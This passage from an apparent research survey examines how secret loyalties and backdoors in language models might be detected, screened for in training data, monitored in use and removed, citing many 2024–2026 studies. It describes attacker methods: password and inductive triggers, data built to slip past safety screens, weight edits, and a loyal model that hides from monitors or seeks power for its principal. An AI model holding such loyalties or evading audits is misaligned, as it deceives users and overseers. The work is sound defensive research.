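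*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports success in detecting sabotage and deception that models do not put into words. Some of its probes combine activations from several layers and many tokens. However, *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) proves that if a trigger follows a rule that looks random to anyone without the key, no efficient probe can do better than guessing on new inputs. A more complex probe would only memorise its training examples. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and describes the worst case, so simpler triggers may still be detectable.

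A probe could in principle detect an unconditional loyalty on ordinary inputs by identifying when the model is processing an opportunity to act on the loyalty. But researchers would first need examples of the model in that state, or a substitute as convenient as Anthropic's yes-or-no questions.

### Comparing principals

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that probes are useful for detection but cannot support claims about causes. A probe might show that the purchasing assistant has an internal representation of a supplier without showing that this representation affects its recommendations. To find a loyalty, an auditor also has to check whether one supplier influences the assistant's choices more than others do.

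2vane's LoyalLens, from July 2026, is an early attempt to detect an inactive loyalty inside a model. It compares two copies of a small language model, one trained to favour a fictional principal and the other trained to be neutral. Their training data differs only in about 120 tokens in the answers, which makes the neutral copy an unusually close matched control. LoyalLens gives both copies the same prompts and trains a linear probe to identify which copy produced a given set of activations. The probe reached an AUROC of 1.00, even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. 2vane obtained the same result with a model from a second family.

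LoyalLens then examines how the models choose between two options by fitting the equation y = α + βm + γc, where y is how strongly the model favours the option that helps the principal, m is how much the principal has at stake, and γc adjusts for another feature of the decision. α measures a general liking for the principal, and β measures whether the principal's interests give the model a reason to act. If the purchasing assistant favours the supplier equally for a £1,000 contract and a £1 million contract, α is positive and β is zero. If it favours the supplier more when the contract is larger, β is positive.

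2vane found that the trained models liked the principal, but found no sign that the principal's interests guided their choices. The models are therefore more like an assistant that overrates a supplier than one that promotes the supplier's interests. β would be more informative about an unconditional loyalty, because a model that weighs gain against risk should respond to the stakes. Measuring β requires the probabilities of the model's answers, but not its activations.

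The perfect score is limited evidence of loyalty, because two models with different training will often have distinguishable activations whether or not either is loyal. 2vane replies that the copies' training differed only in the answers that favoured the principal, so nothing else could have caused the separation. This is good reason to think the loyalty training changed the model's activations even on unrelated prompts, which counts against the idea that a narrow loyalty is invisible while inactive. But the probe may be detecting a side effect of those 120 tokens instead of anything the model uses to favour its principal.

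A real auditor would also rarely have such a control. Making one requires the suspect model's training data and knowledge of which answers the attacker changed, and an auditor who had both would have little need for a probe. The probe's direction did not transfer from one principal to another, so the auditor would need a new pair of models for each suspected principal.

2vane contrasts this result with Lamerton and Roger's 0% detection rate at levels 1 to 3 and says the two studies differ only in the auditor's access, but they also differ in the loyalty and in what the auditor knew. Lamerton and Roger's auditors at those levels did not know who the principal was, and they did not have a loyal model and a matched clean one to learn the difference from.

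### What each method requires

All the methods in the table require some access to the model's internals, although an auditor could estimate LoyalLens's β from answer probabilities alone. The last column shows which kind of loyalty each method suits in principle, because only LoyalLens was tested on a model trained to favour a hidden principal.

| Method | What the auditor must already have | Works while the loyalty is inactive? | Kind of loyalty it suits |
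|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A list of the model's possible outputs | Yes | Conditional, with a fixed trigger in a classifier |
| Microsoft's scanner | A way to measure the changed behaviour | Yes, if the model has memorised the attacker's data | Conditional, with a fixed phrase |
| Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison | A clean public model and a wide range of prompts | Yes, if some prompts come close to the condition | Conditional, with a topic or situation |
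| Anthropic's probe | Inputs that meet the condition | No | Conditional, once active |
| LoyalLens: probe | The principal and a matched clean model | Yes | Either, for a known principal |
| LoyalLens: stakes (β) | The principal and decisions with varied stakes | Only if the loyalty affects answer probabilities | Unconditional |

An auditor who knows neither the condition nor the principal could use some of these methods in sequence. Suppose the comparison with a public model showed that the purchasing assistant processed questions about latex gloves unusually. The auditor could list the companies that sell latex gloves, then vary the contract size for each and see whether the assistant's preference changed. This would avoid testing every principal with every condition. But the initial comparison would probably miss a random password, and it might miss an unconditional loyalty that left similar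 traces on every subject.

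## Training records, monitoring in use and retraining

Some defences don't require anyone to find the activation condition before the model goes into use. A developer can search the training data, monitor what the model does for real users, or retrain it in the hope of removing a loyalty nobody has found.

### Screening the training data

A training conversation that teaches a model a conditional loyalty will usually contain the condition, the principal and the loyal behaviour. Anyone who finds and recognises such a conversation learns all three, which an auditor with only the finished model has to guess.

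Lamerton and Roger tested whether an AI monitor could find tampered conversations. They mixed these with ordinary conversations in three proportions and drew 100 at random from each mixture. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was.

| Tampered share of the data | Expected number in the sample of 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Tampered ones among those rated 5 |
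|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6.3 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3.1 | 3 | 1 |

The tampered share of the top-rated conversations fell from 71% to 60% to 33% across the three mixtures, but the counts are too small to establish a decline. The 95% intervals are 36% to 92%, 23% to 88% and 6% to 79%, so the true share could be the same in all three. The monitor also wrongly flagged exactly two clean conversations in each mixture. If it wrongly flags about 2% of clean conversations whatever the mixture, it catches fewer tampered ones simply because the mixture contains fewer.

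At the highest contamination level, the monitor clearly did better than chance. Seven conversations picked at random would include five or more tampered ones only about once in 2,000 tries. At the lowest level, three picked at random would include a tampered one about 9% of the time, so the monitor's result there could be luck.

Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged example is enough to start an investigation. A person who read it could search the rest of the data for the same politician and the same kind of user, then check the logs to see who added the conversations. If the monitor catches 40% of tampered conversations, roughly its rate in the most contaminated mixture, it will miss every one in a batch of ten only 0.6% of the time.

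The developer still has to pick out that one example from the false alarms. Suppose someone has tampered with 100 conversations in a million. At the same rates, the monitor would flag about 40 of them along with 20,000 clean ones, so a reviewer would have to read about 500 conversations to find each tampered one, which is tedious but possible. With 250 malicious documents among a billion in pre-training, the reviewer would have to read about 200,000 documents to find each malicious one.

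Lamerton and Roger's tampered conversations were also unusually easy to spot because they encouraged political violence. Conversations that taught a purchasing assistant to favour one glove supplier would look like sensible advice about gloves. A monitor that rated them one by one might never give any of them a 5, but counting how often each supplier was recommended across the whole file could reveal the bias.

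Even so, the training data can contain evidence that auditors miss when they question the model. The models trained on these diluted mixtures almost never revealed their loyalty, even to an auditor who knew the principal, but the monitor found at least one tampered conversation in a sample from each mixture.

### What screening can miss

More sophisticated attackers may be able to get tampered data past a monitor. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) argue in *Phantom Transfer* that data-level defences are insufficient. A model can pick up a trait from data that looks innocuous, because the signal is spread across many examples and isn't visible in any one of them.

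This can also happen without an attacker. Developers often train one model on another's answers, a practice called distillation. *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, describes work by Conmy in which models inherited political censorship and a tendency to blackmail this way. Models could inherit the traits even after researchers had removed the documents that obviously displayed them.

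But hidden traits can sometimes be traced. In November 2026, Rosser and colleagues presented a method called GradDiff that identified the trait in the Phantom Transfer data without being told what to look for. Their testbed included both tampered and clean data sets, whereas a developer that suspects tampering in its own data will rarely have a clean version to compare it with.

Sometimes the trigger never appears in the training data. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) calls this an inductive backdoor. The model learns the trigger by generalising from examples that are each harmless on their own, so a developer could search complete training records for the trigger and find nothing.

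Two findings from late 2026 add to doubts about screening. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues asked Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen but still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the screen and succeeded after enough attempts. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues found that tampered data with little effect by itself could create a backdoor once clean data was added. A developer who tested a suspicious batch on its own might therefore wrongly clear it.

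These results are a stronger argument against relying on a monitor than against keeping records. If someone discovers a loyalty two years after release, a developer with complete records can look for its cause, check which other models were trained on the same data, and repeat the training without that data.

Training records will not show a change made outside training. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports on a technique called Lazarus that plants a backdoor through small changes to a model, without retraining, so the training data could be clean. This is why Banerjee wants developers to prevent secret edits to the weights and the training infrastructure as well as to the data.

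### Davidson's three settings

How much a defender can do depends on the developer's security. In his January 2026 note for Forethought, Davidson describes three settings:

- **Plan A:** The company keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data, audits the finished model, and prevents anyone from swapping the model in use for another.
- **Plan B:** The company audits the model and protects it from being swapped, but does not track the data.
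- **Plan C:** The company only audits the model.

Davidson suspected that the leading companies were following Plan C at the time.

Under Plan A, a conditional loyalty loses much of its advantage. Even if auditors could never guess a password, they might find it by searching the training data for odd recurring strings. That search would miss an inductive backdoor. An unconditional loyalty has no trigger to find, but if Kwon is right that it takes far more training data, the attacker has to add many more examples without anyone noticing. Each example may show only mild favouritism, which would make it hard for the developer to spot. Davidson thinks defenders have a strong advantage under Plan A, though he suggests keeping the filtering method secret so that an attacker cannot practise against it.

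Under Plan B, the defender has only the finished model, which helps an attacker who uses a password. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes a benchmark in which some detection methods could flag a tampered model but none reliably brought out the backdoor itself. A developer can refuse to release a flagged model, but cannot tell from the flag who the principal is or what the trigger is. An unconditional loyalty might be easier to find than a password loyalty if it leaves traces inside the model when the model processes ordinary inputs. Davidson considers both kinds of loyalty plausible threats under Plan B and expects the plan to be insufficient in the end.

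Under Plan C, even a perfect audit would not be enough, because the model in use may not be the one that passed. Someone with access could replace it with a disloyal model that no auditor has seen. Whether the loyalty was conditional or unconditional would make little difference, because the replacement would not have to pass an audit. Davidson regards this as purely a security problem.

He would put about 55% of new research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C. Plan A is the better defence, and he thinks companies will probably have adopted it by the time these attacks could be catastrophic. But if very capable AI arrives within a few years, companies may only have time for Plan B.

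### Watching the model in use

An auditor has to guess which inputs meet the activation condition, but in real use the loyalty does nothing unless that condition occurs. If it does occur, a monitor that covers all of the model's traffic will receive the password, topic or situation that the auditor missed, though it must still detect that something is wrong.

If the loyalty activates often, even a poor monitor will probably detect it. In the earlier example, the loyalty activates 1,000 times in a billion uses, so a monitor that detects only 1% of activations has a 99.996% chance of detecting at least one. On average, though, it will miss 99 activations before it detects one. If the loyalty needs to act only once, even a monitor that detects 90% of activations has a 10% chance of missing it.

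Users may also notice behavior that a developer's tests missed. Some saw Grok 4 searching for Musk's views, but if the model had held the same preference without searching, they would have had much less evidence of it.

Records of use can reveal a pattern even when each answer looks reasonable. Suppose the favoured glove supplier faces one rival in each of 200 close tenders a year and would fairly win about half of them. If it wins 130, chance alone would produce a total that high less than once in 10,000 years. By the time the hospital group had this evidence, it would have signed a year's worth of contracts, and it would still need to resubmit some of the bids under another name to check whether the supplier had earned its wins.

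A hospital group can put contracts out to tender again, but other harms are much harder to undo. A monitor that detects a coup as it begins may be too late to stop it, and a secretly loyal model may have passed its loyalty to a successor model before anyone detects it.

A model with a conditional loyalty triggered by a fixed phrase will keep exposing that loyalty under monitoring, while an unconditionally loyal model that knows about the monitor will hold back. Monitoring may then prevent a lot of harm, including hundreds of small favours to the principal, without revealing the loyalty. But it might not deter the model from trying to seize power for the principal. If success would put the principal beyond anyone's reach, the principal loses almost nothing by being found out, so the model has little reason to hold back, however likely detection is.

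Davidson suggests several ways to look for a password loyalty while the model is in use. Developers could watch for unusual activations, or train a smaller model to imitate the suspect model on data without the password. If the two models suddenly diverge on some input, that input may contain the trigger. These methods avoid the main weakness of testing before release, because nobody has to guess the password. Davidson also asks how developers could take advantage of the fact that a model with only a password loyalty can be trusted as long as the password is absent. For example, they might have it check important work where outsiders can't insert text.

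These methods have to work before the model's output takes effect. A developer could hold back a suspicious answer for review, but someone needs time to read it. At Anthropic, people review only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that monitors flag, so a transcript showing an action that serves a secret loyalty might easily go unread even if it is flagged.

### Retraining after Sleeper Agents

If searching fails, a developer could try to train the loyalty out without finding it. In an early test of this idea, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors in models, and the backdoors persisted through standard safety training. Adversarial training, in which researchers provoke bad behaviour and train against it, could even hide a backdoor instead of removing it.

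Later experiments have confirmed that ordinary further training does not reliably remove backdoors. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested models that process both images and text. In one set of tests, training on clean data left the activation rate above 83% for five of six backdoors. In another, it cut one backdoor's activation rate to 0.2%, but the model's score on normal tasks fell from 83.56 to 8.66.

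Training aimed specifically at backdoors has done much better. In his January note, Davidson suggested that a developer could plant ten known passwords in a suspect model and train the model to ignore them, in the hope that it might also stop responding to the attacker's password. He left open whether this would work. Several groups have since tested similar ideas and published the results.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) used models with a backdoor that removed their refusals, much like the helpful-only password in Davidson's note. The attacker's trigger was a random string, a Shakespearean style of writing or a certain sentence structure. The researchers planted a second backdoor in each model without using the attacker's trigger. This backdoor had a known trigger, the word "BadMagic". They then trained the model to refuse harmful requests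 that contained that word.

Across three models and three kinds of trigger, the activation rate of the attacker's backdoor fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. Training one of the models to refuse harmful requests without planting the second backdoor left rates of 24–88%, so the second backdoor evidently contributed to the drop. The method reduced usefulness only slightly in two of the models and by about half a point on a ten-point scale in the third.

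The method seems to work because different triggers produce similar changes inside a model when they lead to the same behaviour. Iwahana and colleagues measured how similar the directions of these changes were, with 1 meaning identical. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8–1.0 for two triggers of the same type and often 0.6–0.8 for triggers of different types. Training the model to ignore one trigger therefore interferes with the others.

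But the defender has to know what sort of behaviour to remove. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the model insult the user, removing it did not reliably remove another that disabled refusals. They suggest planting several backdoors with different behaviours, which would take more computation and might make the model less useful. They did not test the defence against an attacker who had prepared for it.

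Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) likewise add known backdoors and then retrain the model in *Backdoor Collapse*. They report that the average activation rate afterwards was 4.41% and that performance on ordinary tasks stayed within 0.5% of the original. The results held across several types of backdoor, which is more encouraging than Iwahana and colleagues' test with two behaviours.

### When removal carries over

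Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, examined when removing one backdoor also removes another. They used six models and eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. Two backdoors changed the language of the answer, two changed its sentiment, two changed its use of capitals, and the last two made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

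The researchers trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time, then tested the others. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, removing the backdoor that switched to German or either of the backdoors that changed capitals also suppressed the one that switched to French. The two backdoors that produced fixed sentences mostly survived the removal of other backdoors. A control run of the same training without any triggers removed none of the backdoors.

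Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor also removed another when it changed the model's activations in nearly the same way as removing the other backdoor directly. The other backdoor stayed active until the two changes were similar enough, and then its activation rate dropped sharply. The correlation between the distance separating the two changes and the remaining activation rate averaged 0.88 to 0.95 in four models. A defender can't use this measurement to check for an unknown backdoor because it requires inputs that contain its trigger.

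The results may not apply to a loyalty triggered by a topic or situation, because all eight triggers consisted of three odd words and the models might have learned only to ignore strings of that kind. The two fixed sentences both made the model announce a name, but the effect of removing one on the other depended on which was removed. If loyalties to two principals are related in the same way, a developer who planted and removed a loyalty to one glove supplier might leave a loyalty to another intact.

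None of these studies tried to remove a secret loyalty. The backdoors they removed had a simple, fixed effect, whereas a password can also activate a loyalty that leaves the model to choose how to help. Such a model might keep its usual refusals, insult nobody and give a different kind of help every time. It isn't clear which known behaviour a defender should plant and remove to disrupt such a loyalty.

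Davidson also proposes overriding the attacker's password instead of removing it. The developer would plant several passwords for bad behaviour and a master password that cancels them, then keep the master password in the model's instructions during use. If this works, the master password would cancel the attacker's password too. The loyalty would remain in the model, however, and the attacker's password would work again if anyone removed the master password.

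### Looking for the parts that backdoors share

In *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"), Antipov (8 November 2026) reported on three defences that do not search for the trigger. One of them steers any harmful association into a separate block of the network during training, and the developer switches that block off before release. Antipov writes that this cut activation rates from 100% to 0–10% in most tests, across four model families.

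Another is meant for a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour and has no clean copy of the model. It comes from Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, which had already appeared in March. The method works like this:

1. The defender makes several pairs of copies of the suspect model. In each pair, one copy learns a new backdoor and the other trains only on clean data.
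2. Subtracting the weights of one copy from those of the other shows what the new backdoor changed.
3. Components that change again and again, whatever the trigger and behaviour, are probably part of the machinery that backdoors share.
4. The defender removes or resets those components in the suspect model and briefly retrains it to restore its fluency.

Li and Kim chose this approach because they found that a backdoor is spread across the network. In a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, they undid the attacker's changes to successive blocks of the network. The backdoor kept working until they had undone the changes in at least 12 consecutive blocks. It also kept working when they shuffled the changes between blocks. Removing a single suspicious component would therefore probably not disable the backdoor.

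They report that the method consistently removed backdoors that changed an answer's sentiment, caused refusals or inserted code. It requires less knowledge than Iwahana and colleagues' method, which assumes that the defender knows the type of behaviour. But it still looks for a link between a trigger and a behaviour. An unconditional loyalty has no such link, so it may not involve the components that backdoors share.

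### The Ghost Hunt experiment

A user who downloads a model might want to disable a possible backdoor without retraining it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in November 2026 on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, using activation steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. They were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that are labelled in their names as having had their refusals removed. Individuals upload most of these models, and a user would find it hard to tell whether someone had also added a backdoor.

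They derived a steering direction from the simple questions used to build Anthropic's probe, which had been very good at detecting when a backdoor was about to act. Steering along it worked no better than steering in a random direction, and no single steering intervention switched off the backdoors across a whole family of models without breaking the models. Evidently, a direction that can be used to predict what a model is about to do may not work for changing what it does. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would have to know the trigger to build it.

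### How anyone could tell that removal had worked

Testers can enter the trigger to check whether the behaviour has been removed, but it may also fail to appear because the model is too damaged to do much of anything. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) sets a better standard: after removal, the model should answer a prompt with the trigger as if the trigger were absent, and otherwise behave as before. For the purchasing assistant, a tender with the phrase should get the same recommendation as an identical tender without it.

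A model could meet that standard and still retain most of the backdoor. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied backdoors in adapters, small sets of extra weights that people attach to a published model. To suppress a backdoor without knowing its trigger, they measured how the adapter's effect changed when a request ended with a harmless phrase such as "thank you", then removed the main direction of that change. The backdoor's activation rate fell from 60.4% to zero.

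Fu and Gao then retrained the cleaned models on five examples of the backdoor. For most removal methods they tested, including the one from *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, the activation rate returned to 92–100% after one pass through the examples. A model that had never had the backdoor was still at 0% after one pass and reached 100% after two. The cleaned models relearned the backdoor faster because part of it remained in them.

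The comparison with a clean model is essential, but it would have shown no difference if Fu and Gao had made it only after two passes, when the rate was 100% in both cases. Their more thorough removal method kept the rate at zero after one pass and held it to about 43% after two in their larger test. This makes the model harder to tamper with again, but does not show that the method would work on a loyalty in a complete model.

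Relearning matters less if nobody shows the model such examples again. But an attacker who still had access, or a developer who unknowingly reused the tampered data, could revive the loyalty with far less effort than it took to plant.

All these tests require the trigger, which a defender removing an unknown loyalty doesn't have. The defender can only test the removal method on other models. An independent team could plant loyalties in 60 models, give the models to the defender to treat without revealing the principals or conditions, and then check each one with its real trigger. If the method removed all 60 loyalties, the defender could be 95% confident that it fails less than about 5% of the time on loyalties of that kind. This result might not apply to a real attacker's loyalty, which could be of a different kind.

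Once someone finds the tampered data, a developer with complete training records has a more dependable option. It can return to a version of the model saved before training on that data and retrain from there without it. This may be expensive, but nobody has to judge whether the loyalty is gone from the affected weights.

An unconditional loyalty has no trigger to test before and after retraining, and nobody has yet reported an attempt to remove such a loyalty. If the purchasing assistant recommends the best bid in every test after retraining, the loyalty may be gone, or retraining may only have made the assistant more cautious about slanting its recommendations.
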